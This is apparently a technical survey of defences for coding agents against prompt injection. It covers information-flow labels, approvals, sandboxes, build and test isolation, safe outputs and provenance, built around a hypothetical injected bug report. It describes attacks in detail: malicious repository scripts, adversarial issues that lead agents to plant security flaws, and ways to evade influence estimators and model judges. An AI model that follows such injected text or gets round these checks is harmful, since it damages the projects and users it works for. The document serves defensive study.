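If the labels are correct and every call passes through the check, a call that violates the policy never runs, whatever the model outputs, even if an injection has completely taken over the model.

Costa and colleagues show that their tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Under this property, if the secret data had been different but the agent had made the same sequence of calls, every public destination would have received the same data.

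The property doesn't cover implicit flows. If an agent reads a private crash log and then decides whether to close a public issue, anyone watching the issue learns something about the log. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every public write after the agent has read a secret. The property also doesn't cover timing channels.

The guarantee doesn't make the agent's text reliable either. One AgentDojo injection tells the agent to recommend a particular place to visit. FIDES lets the recommendation through because no tool call has changed, though an interface could mark the text as untrusted.

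### Results by type of task

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by how much the agent's actions depend on data. In 26 tasks, one fixed sequence of calls works whatever the data contains, such as when the agent forwards three emails without reading them. Another 51 have a fixed sequence but require a model to process untrusted text, for example to summarise the emails. The remaining 20 are data dependent, so the right calls depend on what the agent finds.

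These are the completion rates with OpenAI's o1 model and no attacks:

| Suite | Share of tasks that are data dependent | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent with taint tracking | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

In banking and Slack, the share of tasks FIDES completed almost matched the share that aren't data dependent (56% and 57%). The match is partly luck, since agents sometimes completed data-dependent tasks by guessing. But it suggests that a better model would complete few more tasks in these suites, because the remaining ones require the agent to act on untrusted text. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed with an earlier model, GPT-4o, required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions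 in it, which is much like fixing a reported bug.

Hiding data in variables hurt only in the travel suite. The policies let most travel tools run in an untrusted context anyway, so the variables just made the work harder.

With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES, after Costa and colleagues discounted three cases that AgentDojo had scored as successes. With the policy checks turned off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES because the agent could expand a variable and continue. FIDES therefore depends on the policy checks for security, while hiding data in variables preserves utility.

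The labels made the test easier than real use. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a field marked as trusted. They also left constrained decoding out of the tested agent because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so the results don't cover the feature most relevant to reading a bug report.

### Approvals as a measure of autonomy

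A task can still continue after a call is refused if a person can approve the call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because the defended agent had to work alone, while the undefended agent would, in practice, need approval for each consequential action. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, runs read-only tools freely but asks before using others.

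Their measures start from v(τ), the number of calls in a run τ that violate the policy and therefore need a person's approval:

- Approval load is the sum of v(τ) over all the tasks the agent completes.
- TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k. TCR@0 is the share it completes with no help.

The load excludes failed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing more often. It therefore means little without the completion rate. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the person approves every legitimate call and stops every malicious one.

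With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with none (TCR@0) | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with taint tracking | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planner access to the labels and policies. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the agent can check the label of its own context. The agent is instructed to call a planning tool before it expands a variable, explaining why it needs the contents and listing the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then either ask the user to endorse the contents, which keeps the context trusted, or expand the variable without endorsement and let the context become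 tainted.

The right choice depends on what the agent has to do next. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a protected tool, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. If the agent only has to show the user some text, it can accept the taint without asking for anything. The model chooses between these routes, but ordinary code decides when a call needs approval, so an injection can't make the agent skip a required approval.

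Seeing the labels didn't help every model. With GPT-4o, TCR@0 fell from 50.3% under FIDES to 42.5% under Prudentia, and the approval load rose from 7.8 to 23.8. With that model, Prudentia also cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as an ordinary agent with taint tracking, though Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

On simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia needed no approvals, but the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post. Taint tracking gave an ordinary agent almost no benefit there, because the pages contained other people's text, so every consequential call needed approval. A coding agent that starts by reading an issue would have the same problem.

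Suppose the agent makes 40 calls to fix issue 412, and 15 of them are edits or commands. If it reads the issue first, taint tracking requires 15 approvals, as many as for an agent without labels. If the maintainer endorses the issue, that one approval is enough until the agent reads a fixture. But if the maintainer overlooks the injected sentence, the endorsement also authorises the change to the build configuration. With separate approvals, the maintainer would see that change on its own, if they were still reading the requests by then.

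### Joining every label or estimating influence

Many of those approvals are unnecessary. Suppose that, after the fix, the maintainer asks the same agent to update the year in the licence file. The issue is irrelevant to this edit, but it is still in the context, and the conservative rule joins the labels of all inputs, so the edit is tainted. Influence-based methods instead label an output using only the labels of the inputs that affected it.

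Costa and colleagues describe two such methods. One, by Siddiqui and others, finds the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. This preserves much of the conservative rule's logic, since the new response can't copy text that the model didn't receive, but an attacker might still influence which messages the analysis keeps. The other, RTBAS, estimates influence either by asking a model to judge it or by using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes. If the estimate is wrong, the output gets the wrong label.

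*SafeFlow* (2026), which covers multi-agent systems, usefully limits the role of models' judgements. A model may point to evidence about where data came from, but its explanation can't clear a taint. A risky action goes ahead only if rules about the task's needs and the permitted target allow it.

### NeuroTaint and TaintBench

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes estimation furthest. Its system, NeuroTaint, searches the record of a finished run for paths from sources (tools that return untrusted text) to sinks (tools with consequences).

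1. It builds a graph of tool calls and memory operations, so it can connect text that an agent stored in one session to an action in another.
2. For each use of a sink, it compares the arguments with the untrusted text that could have reached it. It looks for a unique marker that it had inserted into the source, then for shared sequences of characters, then for similar meaning, and finally for similar meaning in small pieces of a long document.
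3. If nothing matches, it replaces the untrusted text with a neutral placeholder and asks a model whether the agent would still have made the call.

They tested it on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted text influences the sink in half of the scenarios.

| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with influence | 200 | 187 | 108 |
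| Text determined which tool the agent used | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Text crossed between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| All without influence | 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Source and sink both used, but unconnected | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Output merely on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |

These figures are a poor guide to FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it. In one scenario, a poisoned search result causes an agent to send its findings to an attacker's address instead of running code. Cai and colleagues count this as an attack that FIDES misses, because the search result's text doesn't appear in the tool call. But under the conservative rule, the search result taints the whole context, and a policy requiring a trusted context would block the call. The FIDES baseline seems to look for known paths between tools instead of applying the context label. It also flagged nothing in four of the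 20 frameworks, possibly because of how the experimenters connected it.

The scenarios that cross sessions are a fairer criticism, since a context label disappears when the session ends unless something like Tether's file labels preserves it. The conservative rule would also falsely taint the sink in any of the 140 unconnected scenarios where the agent read the source first, while NeuroTaint raised one false alarm.

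NeuroTaint flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output shared only a topic with the source. This is a concern for coding, where an edit to a date parser will resemble a report about that parser whether or not the report prompted the edit.

### Why an estimate gives up the guarantee

If the source labels are right, the conservative rule can make only one kind of mistake, which is to restrict an action that was safe. An estimate of influence can also clear an action that an attacker caused. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 scenarios with influence, or 6.5%. If a policy relied on its verdicts, and an attacker filed ten differently worded issues that each had an independent 6.5% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one would escape is

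1 − 0.935¹⁰ ≈ 0.49.

An attacker could probably evade NeuroTaint more often than the TaintBench scenarios did, since they weren't designed to evade it. Ten of the 13 misses involved text whose wording had changed or whose signal had weakened on the way to the sink, and an attacker can write text that encourages rewording. The model that judges whether a call would still have happened also reads the original history, including the injection, so an attacker can write text aimed at that model too.

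NeuroTaint isn't presented as a replacement for a policy check, since it audits completed runs and doesn't block calls, as Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Defense*. Their own system, for agents that extract hidden text from images, keeps a conservative context label and adds an audited way to promote data to trusted. In a small test, promotion raised the completion rate for legitimate tasks from 67% to 100%, and no attacks succeeded. Like FIDES, the system depends on every tool call passing through the trusted layer.

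Estimates of influence could still help maintainers judge approval requests. When the conservative label stops an edit to the build configuration, the request could quote the sentence in issue 412 that probably prompted the edit. If the estimate is wrong, the maintainer sees the wrong sentence, but the edit still needs their approval.

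## Running repository tests and build scripts

A typed handoff, a CaMeL policy or a context label can determine whether an agent may run a project's tests, but none of them controls what the tests do. A test command executes whatever code the repository contains. That code has all the rights of the process that runs it, so it can read any file and connect to any server that the process can. Its output then returns to the model as text.

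*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) measured what happens when this code is malicious. It paired 85 harmful goals, such as stealing a file, with repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In one set of runs, each repository contained a script that ran whenever the agent tested or imported the project. The harmful action took effect in all 85 runs, and again in all 85 with Drift, a defence in which one model writes a plan and another checks each tool call against it. Any sensible plan for a repair includes running the tests, so these checks couldn't detect the attack. AgentSpec, which compares commands with fixed rules, reduced the number to 17, mostly because one rule blocked all use of Python. In runs without an attack, its rules blocked about a quarter of the agent's tool calls.

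### Code that runs implicitly

A short command can start many programs that it doesn't name.

| Code | When it runs |
|---|---|
| Test configuration and shared test helpers | Before the first test, even if the agent selects only one |
| The project and the packages it imports | When a test loads them |
| Build recipes | When the agent builds the project, or runs a test command that builds it first |
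| Install scripts | When the agent installs or updates a package |
| Git hooks and filters (programs Git runs at set points) | When the agent commits, and during some other Git operations |
| Editor tasks, agent hooks and virtual environments (a project's private copies of Python) | When someone opens the project later, often outside the agent's sandbox |

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many published exploits of coding agents to checks that approve a name, such as a command or a path, when the effect depends on the program or file the name refers to. For instance, an approved Git command can run a program specified in the repository's configuration. A list of permitted commands doesn't prevent this, because the Git command itself is permitted.

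### Labels in a test run

Suppose the contributor who filed issue 412 also submits pull request 431, which changes the date parser, adds a test and adjusts the test configuration. The maintainer asks the agent to run the tests and report the result. Let M be the maintainer, C the contributor and V the people who wrote the vendored packages.

| Item | Possible writers |
|---|---|
| The command to run the tests | {M} |
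| Test files on the main branch | {M} |
| Vendored packages | {V} |
| Files that the pull request changed | {M, C} |
| The test process, once it has loaded all of these | {M, V, C} |
| Files the process writes, such as caches and coverage reports | {M, V, C} |
| The output | {M, V, C} |
| The agent's context after it reads the output | {M, V, C} |

The process gains a writer each time it loads another person's code, so by the join rule its output takes the lowest integrity of everything executed to produce it:

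output label = command label ⊔ labels of all code executed ⊔ labels of all data read

A line such as "214 passed" normally comes from the test runner, but any code loaded into the same process can print that line or change the runner's counts.

The join rule also covers confidentiality. If the process could have read the release password, the agent can't post the results on a public pull request. Removing the password before the run avoids this restriction.

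Test output can be untrusted even when no stranger has submitted code. If the tests on the main branch import one of the 700 vendored files, the test output taints the agent's context, and a policy that requires a trusted context blocks the next edit. The agent then gets one attempt at the repair and can't use the failure message to correct it.

Twin Agent's editing agent reads command output directly, so its high repair rate doesn't show how well an agent would do without that output.

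### Disposable sandboxes

A sandbox limits what code can do without having to determine who wrote it. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a sandbox that needs no administrator rights and adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's start time, so an agent can use a new one for every test run. On their workstation, starting the same command in Docker, a common container system, took about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. The user lists the folders a command may read or write and the servers it may contact, and Sandlock blocks access to any others. The test runner pytest, the build tool make and the JavaScript runtime node all worked unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

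Sandlock can also capture a command's changes to files, then apply, discard or keep them for inspection. For pull request 431, the harness could run the tests without credentials or network access and discard every file they wrote. It would have to install packages beforehand, or allow network access during installation and withdraw it when the test runner starts, which Sandlock supports. Sandlock can't take back anything a program has already sent over the network.

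Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allowed permitted actions and stopped forbidden ones, and all ten passed. This confirms that the rules work, but none of the checks tried to escape the sandbox. For hostile code from many users, Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system. A public project that automatically tests strangers' pull requests is close to that situation.

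Discarding the files that a process writes is as important as confining the process. Commey tested a sandbox modelled on those in deployed agents. Its commands can read anything, but they can write only to the project and a temporary folder, and they have no network access. Of 21 attacks through programs that the agent ran, 12 succeeded. So did all eight attacks that left a file in the project for another tool to run later.

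Commey's own system, ZTAC, prevented all 29 of these attacks, though it held seven of them for a person to review. Before deciding on a request, it works out which file or program the request will actually affect. It requires approval to write files that other tools may run, such as editor tasks. However, a program started by ZTAC can't start another program, which would probably prevent most builds. Three of 46 harmless operations failed, including starting a subprocess and creating a virtual environment. A harness that keeps only the text of a patch and discards the rest of the workspace gets much of the same protection more simply.

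Neither system raises the label of the output. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that a compromised step can still shape the data it passes to the next one.

### Why the build recipe has to be trusted

The repository often defines the command that the sandbox runs. For example, `make test` executes whatever recipe the project lists under that name. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) describes a case where secrecy depends on this recipe. Roy uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's files contain unpublished or licensed models, which must not enter the agent's context because the context is sent off the machine. But the compiler has to read those files to build the program.

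Roy classified 15 routes by which their contents could reach the agent. The harness's permission rules and its sandbox both covered two routes, the sandbox alone covered seven, and the permission rules alone covered one. Neither covered the other five:

- a build recipe that prints a protected file
- the compiler, in a mode that prints its input
- the project's version history
- a script that the harness runs automatically
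- an external tool server

The controls can match a command's text or a file's path, but not the program reading the file. Roy tried only two of the routes and classified the rest from the configuration, the documentation and known behaviour. The count comes from a single setup and doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

The agent can still use the build recipe to access protected files as long as it can edit the recipe or choose its options, because the build has permission to read those files. Roy discusses a broker, a separate account that owns the files and the recipe. The agent may send the broker only a code version's identifier, and receives a filtered reply. A person then has to maintain the recipe. Roy considers this suitable when the protected files are stable, but not when the agent is supposed to help develop them.

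To protect integrity, the test and build instructions must also come from a trusted source. If pull request 431 can change the test configuration, the contributor decides what the approved command runs. The author of the injected sentence in issue 412 gains similar control if the agent follows it and edits the build configuration. The harness should therefore take the test command, test configuration and build recipe from the main branch, and apply only the other changes in the pull request. The contributor's date parser still runs, but the maintainers control how it is built and tested.

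### Labels in the operating system

The harness can't observe which files a command used, but the kernel, the core of the operating system, can. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels to processes, files and network connections in the kernel, much as HiStar and Flume did. A process that reads a labelled file takes on that file's label and passes it to every program it starts and every file it writes. Rules can then block an action, stop the process or send the agent a warning. For example, a maintainer could forbid any process that has read files from pull request 431 from changing the build configuration or connecting to the network.

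These rules still apply when a script or compiled program performs the action. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 190 simulated coding sessions, based on 38 rules from real projects, such as a requirement to run the tests before committing. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three defences that check prompts or tool calls detected 34% to 40%. Those defences did worst when the violation happened inside a subprocess or behind a harmless-looking command.

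ActPlane's errors came largely from its rules, which a model had translated from English. One round of revision fixed 26 of the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to correct. The sessions represent agents that break a project's rules rather than attackers who study ActPlane, so they are good evidence that it covers subprocesses but weaker evidence that it is secure.

ActPlane's labels apply to a whole process, so one untrusted import taints everything the test run prints afterwards. This makes the labels more useful for containing a test run than for recovering trusted output from it. A harness could recover some of that output by running groups of tests in separate processes and accepting the output of any group that had loaded only trusted code. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this approach.

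To limit label creep, Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh process, which clears the labels. Trusted software outside the tainted process would have to start the new one, since otherwise a malicious test could clear its own label. ActPlane prevents an agent from removing labels set by a higher authority.

*Tether* has a policy that denies untrusted writes to trusted files, but it exempts any file whose confidentiality level is "Internal" or lower. The build configuration of a public project isn't confidential, so the exemption would let a tainted process change it.

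Commands also affect each other through settings and environment variables, which are values that a process passes to the programs it starts. *MOSAIC* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that records what each command leaves behind and tags anything from an untrusted source. When a later command uses something tagged, the monitor checks whether the result fits the user's task. For example, if a setup step makes Git use the hooks in an untrusted repository, the monitor tags that setting and intervenes when a later commit is about to run one of those hooks. The paper outlines this defence but doesn't test it. The monitor would probably need a description of what every command reads and writes, which is a lot of work for the range of tools in a typical build.

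### Judging system calls during the run

AgentBouncer decides what to allow during the run, so a maintainer doesn't have to predict what each task will need, as with fixed rules. It intercepts system calls, which are the requests programs make to the kernel to open a file, start a program or use the network, and holds each one until it decides. It settles most requests using a list of 60 permitted patterns, and most of the others using earlier decisions from the same run. A language model judges the rest. It refuses any request that looks unsafe, and the less necessary a request seems, the more confident the model has to be that it is safe.

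An average repair task involved 28,167 decisions, and the model made fewer than eight of them. The agent solved 72.9% of tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it. In the repositories with a malicious script, successful attacks fell from 85 to 6. Across all four kinds of attack in the study, which included injected prompts and malicious tools, the success rate fell from 99.4% to 10.6%.

Most of the remaining successes were ambiguous actions, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. The model also has no access to what a program writes to a file. Partly for that reason, 5 of 20 attempts to add malicious code to a shell's startup file succeeded.

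Joos and Pradel also tested the permitted list without the model, refusing any request not on it. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of tasks. They use this result to argue that fixed policies can't anticipate open-ended work. This was a harsh test of fixed policies, because the list didn't allow the agent to write to the repository. A list that also permitted edits to the project's source folders might have done much better.

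AgentBouncer offers no guarantee, because its model reads the task description, the tool call and the agent's explanation, and an injection could have influenced all three. The harmful actions in the test came from an existing collection, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts to AgentBouncer. Joos and Pradel also note that the model may not recognise code that does its damage later, such as in an automated job that runs after the agent has finished.

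### Typed test results

Since none of these systems makes test output trusted, the agent needs a way to learn from a test run without reading that output. Ordinary code can convert the results into a fixed format, as in the typed handoff for bug reports. The simplest format lists pass or fail for each test the maintainers already know. The contributor chose the name of the test added in pull request 431, so the converter should replace it with a number.

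If a project has 600 tests, and each can pass, fail or not finish, a full report of the results carries up to 600 × log₂ 3 ≈ 951 bits, more than a 100-character hint. The converter can reduce this to log₂ 601 ≈ 9.2 bits per run, or about 138 bits over 15 runs, by reporting only the first failing test.

A pass or fail result alone gives the agent poor feedback. Roy argues that a broker that returns only this result removes the loop of editing, building and correcting, while a broker that returns the failure message reveals the protected line quoted in it. Roy wanted to keep code secret, but a filter that protects integrity can let more through. The agent may read the maintainers' own code, so the converter can safely identify the failed check by its line number in a maintained test file. It can also include an error type from a fixed list and any numbers involved.

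For issue 412, the agent could learn that the check on line 57 expected 1970 and got 2070. It could then read that line and would have most of what it needs to correct the patch. It would learn less about a failure caused by unusual punctuation in a date, because the converter would have to leave out the text. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have measured how many repairs an agent completes with this kind of feedback.

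A test result can be false even if it follows a fixed format. The contributor's parser runs in the same process as the tests, so it could alter the test runner and make every test appear to pass. If the project automatically merges pull requests that pass, the contributor could get the pull request merged this way.

Comparing test results with expected values is safer outside the sandbox. A trusted program can send a date to the contributor's parser and compare the year it returns with the expected one. The contributor's code can't alter that comparison, though it could still recognise the test dates and give the right answers only for those. A reviewer might notice such code.

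### Choosing controls for pull request 431

The remedies control different things, and their measured costs are mostly small.

| Remedy | What it controls | Measured cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Files, servers and resources a command may use | About 5 ms per command | Content of the output |
| ZTAC | The same, plus writes to files that other tools may run | 8.5 to 18.4 ms per program; 3 of 46 operations failed | Content of the output; most builds probably fail |
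| ActPlane | Actions of labelled processes, including subprocesses | 1.9% on a replayed agent session; up to 8.4% on a build of Linux | Violations that no rule describes |
| AgentBouncer | System calls that a model judges unsafe | 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task | Ambiguous or delayed harm |
| Typed results | What the agent can learn from the output | Not measured | False results |

A harness could test pull request 431 in this order:

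1. Copy the main branch into a new workspace with its packages already installed.
2. Apply the pull request, except for changes to test configuration, build recipes, hooks and editor settings. Show those changes to the maintainer.
3. Run the tests in a sandbox with no credentials and no network access.
4. Convert the results outside the sandbox and give the agent only the typed values.
5. Discard the workspace.

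This procedure can't automatically test a pull request whose main purpose is to change the build or add a package. In those cases, the maintainer has to review the recipe or the new package before the tests run.

ActPlane and AgentBouncer would add little to this procedure, because the sealed workspace contains no secrets and nothing in it survives the run. They are more useful on a developer's own computer, which also holds the developer's passwords and other projects, and where the agent may need the network for much of its work.

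## Labelling the code and commits an agent writes

Once the tests pass, an agent's patch leaves its workspace and enters the project's history, where later agents will read it. Suppose the agent has read issue 412, fixed the date parser and is about to submit the change. The patch depends on the maintainer's request and the contributor's report, so by the join rule its possible writers are {M, C}, where M is the maintainer and C the contributor. Submitting the patch from an account the maintainer trusts doesn't change what the model had read when it wrote the code. The patch should therefore start with the issue's label and keep it until someone with the authority to raise it has reviewed the code.

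### From issue 412 to the next agent

GitHub's integrity levels depend mostly on accounts and merges, so they can rise while the contributor's influence stays the same. The table follows the change through pull request 433, which the agent opens from a branch of the project's own repository. The table leaves out the people who wrote the vendored packages.

| Stage | Possible writers | GitHub's level |
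|---|---|---|
| Issue 412 | {C} | unapproved |
| Patch in the agent's workspace | {M, C} | not yet labelled |
| Commit on a side branch | {M, C} | no documented rule |
| Pull request 433, before review | {M, C} | approved |
| Pull request 433, after review | {M} for the lines the maintainer examined, {M, C} for the rest | approved |
| Merged code | the same as after review | merged |
| Context of the next agent that reads the code | the join of the lines it reads | merged |

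The level first rises when the pull request opens. GitHub counts pull requests from a project's own branches as approved, but an agent working from an outsider's report can have such a branch created. An agent account on the list of trusted bots would also get this level. If the agent quotes the report from issue 412 in the description of pull request 433, a second agent whose minimum level is "approved" can read the text that the filter withheld from it in the issue.

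The merge raises the level again. Suppose the first agent saved the contributor's reproduction script as a regression test, including a comment with an instruction for anyone editing the parser to change the build configuration too. The maintainer checks the parser closely, glances at the test and merges both. The comment now has the highest level in the project, even though nobody endorsed it. Months later, a refactoring agent that is allowed to read only merged content opens the test and finds the instruction.

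Keeping the contributor's label on the code forever would be safe but impractical, because every later edit based on those lines would inherit it. Review before a merge is the natural point to endorse the code, provided that it raises the labels of only the lines somebody examined. Git can report which commit last changed each line, so ordinary code could look up a line's label in a protected table of commits. Commits that only reformat a file would need special treatment, since Git would otherwise attribute every line they reformat to them.

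### Safe outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows limits what an agent can write as well as what it can read. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains the design on the assumption that an agent will try to write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it legitimately has. The details are in GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October. For pull request 433, the process would be:

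1. The maintainer declares which kinds of change the workflow may make, such as one pull request and one comment.
2. The agent runs with read-only access to GitHub. When it wants to make a change, it calls a tool that checks the request's format and adds it to a file.
3. After the agent exits, GitHub passes the file to a separate job that has permission to write.
4. That job checks the format and number of the requests, cleans their text, removes links to sites outside any list the maintainer has set, and checks which repository each request targets.
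5. The job makes the changes that pass.

This resembles OpenSSH's monitor, except that the privileged job handles the agent's requests after the agent has exited, so the agent can't use the answers to plan another attempt in the same run.

Several rules guard against a hostile agent. If the agent submits four pull requests where the limit is three, GitHub rejects all four. By default, a comment goes to the issue that started the run, whatever issue number the agent supplies. The privileged job measures a patch's size and ignores the agent's figure. But the limits apply to each run separately, so a contributor whose issues start the workflow automatically can get more changes by filing more issues.

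The rules for code are stricter. Pull requests open as drafts by default, and the merge tool never merges into the default branch. The job also checks patches for protected files. The specification gives `pyproject.toml`, which normally holds a Python project's build configuration, as an example of a file that a maintainer might exempt. This implies that the file is protected by default. If so, the check would catch the edit requested in the injected sentence in issue 412. Because there is an auto-merge setting, a maintainer who wants a person to endorse every patch should require human approval before any merge.

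A maintainer can preview all the changes without making them. A threat detector can also run in a mode that warns about suspicious output. If it flags a run in this mode, the job still opens a new pull request but adds a prominent caution. The job also turns a push to an existing pull request into a new pull request, and cancels actions that are harder to review, such as applying issue labels. This is sensible for labels because they can serve as approvals.

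Passing these checks shouldn't raise the patch's label. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content while staying within the limits, and that the agent controls the content of any code it pushes.

### Harmful patches from ordinary tool calls

*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* showed that a false report can lead an agent to write a harmful patch. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* tests this on a larger scale with SWEADV, a benchmark of 750 malicious issues based on 150 real repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each issue keeps the original bug and adds a plausible technical requirement that would introduce one of five security flaws. In one example, the agent fixes a bug in the astronomy library Astropy but adds a helper function that runs any command stored in an environment variable.

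The experimenters gave the issues to mini-swe-agent with three models. On average, 51.7% of runs produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the planted flaw. The malicious text didn't noticeably reduce the rate of successful repairs. With GPT-5-Mini, the agent fixed 63.5% of the bugs when given the malicious issues and 55.3% when given the originals, perhaps because the added requirements included useful hints. The experimenters also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 206 issues that had worked against all three models, and for 85.4% of them it produced a flawed patch that passed the tests.

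These rates are for carefully prepared issues. The experimenters had a model write each one, tried it on a separate repair agent and kept it only if that agent inserted the flaw. An attacker could do the same privately before filing an issue. The flaws also take their input from environment variables, so the attacker would need a way to set those variables later.

The attack doesn't require tool calls that look abnormal, though the benchmark didn't record whether any did. The agent reads code, edits it and runs tests, as it would for any bug. Limiting the agent to certain files wouldn't help much, because the malicious issue connects the flaw to the function that the genuine repair changes.

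Automated checks missed many of the attacks:

| What the detector examined | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The issue, using a model with guidance on suspicious signs | 62.3% |
| The patch, using two static analysers (programs that search code for known flaws) | 39.4% |
| The patch and the analysers' findings, using a model | 55.4% |
| The issue, the patch and the findings, using a model | 65.9% |

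The best model reached 75.8% with all three kinds of evidence. In a sample of 600 attacks that the combined detectors missed, the model treated the flaw as part of an ordinary fix or feature in 359 and looked for an explicit statement of malicious intent in another 161. Detectors make too many errors for a clean result to justify raising a patch's label.

### What a reviewer has to see

The maintainer has to decide independently whether each change in pull request 433 is necessary. Comparing the patch with the issue isn't enough, because an attacker can request the flaw in the issue, and the patch will then match it. A correct repair of the date parser doesn't need a function that runs commands, however well the contributor explains it.

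The review page therefore needs to show that the patch derives from an outsider's issue and identify which changes go beyond the maintainer's request. It should include every changed line in the tests, fixtures and generated files, and make hidden characters visible. If the maintainer doesn't examine a new 600-line fixture, approving the pull request shouldn't endorse it.

A second agent can help find problems, but it can't provide the endorsement by itself. Once it has read the patch, its context has the label {M, C}, so relying on its approval would break the robustness condition of Myers and colleagues. *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (Sidot, 2026) found that reviewing agents in a simulated five-agent pipeline often approved harmful code derived from an outside issue when the issue claimed that someone had already approved it.

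An approval must also identify the exact content it covers. Suppose the maintainer approves pull request 433 on Monday and the agent pushes another commit on Tuesday, after reading a new comment from the contributor. The approval should apply only to Monday's commit. Human approvals need the same rule that GitHub uses for agents' own reviews. GitHub attaches each review to the commit the agent saw, even if a newer commit has arrived.

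### Changes behind an approved file

An approval can become outdated even if the approved file stays the same. Suppose the maintainer merges pull request 433 and then approves the file that defines the project's release job. The job also reads the build configuration, so a later edit to that configuration can change what the job publishes.

Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often commits in 20 public repositories changed files that an approved run would read without changing the approved file itself. Each repository had a file that someone might approve, usually a workflow, and other files that the approved run would read. Of the 542 commits that changed at least one of these files, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. These were ordinary development commits, with no attacker involved.

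Let A be all the repository files a run is configured to read, including the approved file, and S the files whose contents the approval records. The approval is sound if S ⊇ A, so that no relevant change can escape it. It is exact if S = A, so that no irrelevant change cancels it. The study covered 5,251 commits, and the choice of S would have had these effects:

| What the approval records | Commits that would cancel it | Relevant commits it would miss |
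|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| Every file the run reads | 542 | 0 |
| The whole commit | 5,251 | 0 |

Hossen recommends approving a whole commit wherever possible. This works for pull request 433, which may receive only a few commits before the merge, but the next commit would cancel a standing permission, such as letting an agent run the release command for the next month. Recording every file the run reads, and tying the approval to those files instead, would require a new approval on about one commit in ten.

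The study concerns approvals of deployments and commands, so it doesn't measure how often reviews of pull requests become outdated. Its 54.6% figure depends heavily on three repositories, which supplied 203 of the 296 commits. Hossen also included only cases where the approved file relied on other files. Still, on a local copy of one project, changing one line in a settings file lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero, and a check of the approved policy file didn't detect the change.

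Listing the files correctly is difficult. When Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to list them, their records covered every necessary file in 59 of 62 runs. But in 16 runs on one cloud deployment, they chose five different sets of files, and two of the records left out all 42 files that described the deployment. Both records had valid fingerprints of the files they included, so checking the fingerprints wouldn't reveal the omission. Hossen therefore advises treating an agent's list as a proposal and taking the real list from a source that ordinary code can check, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs.

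### Signatures and build provenance

Several existing standards produce signed records about code, but these mostly don't show who influenced it. A commit signature shows that the holder of a key signed that exact commit. If the agent's service signs the commit in pull request 433, the signature is valid whether or not the contributor influenced the code. gittuf, a security layer for Git, adds signed rules about who may change which branches and files, so it can show that the agent had permission to make the change.

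Build provenance begins later, when source code is built into a package. SLSA, a framework for securing that process, defines records of how a build service produced a package and from what source. According to Hossen, GitHub's artifact attestations record the workflow, commit and event behind a build. The record for a release containing the repaired parser would identify a merged commit but wouldn't show that the commit derived from a stranger's report.

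in-toto is more adaptable. A project uses it to define the steps of its production process, who may perform each one, and rules for the materials that go in and the products that come out. None of these standards appears to have a dedicated field for text that influenced a change, but a project could define "repair" as a step in in-toto and list the issue among its materials. For pull request 433, the record could include:

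- fingerprints of the maintainer's request and of issue 412 as the agent received it
- the commit the agent started from
- every other tool result in the agent's context, with its label
- a fingerprint of the patch, and the resulting label {M, C}

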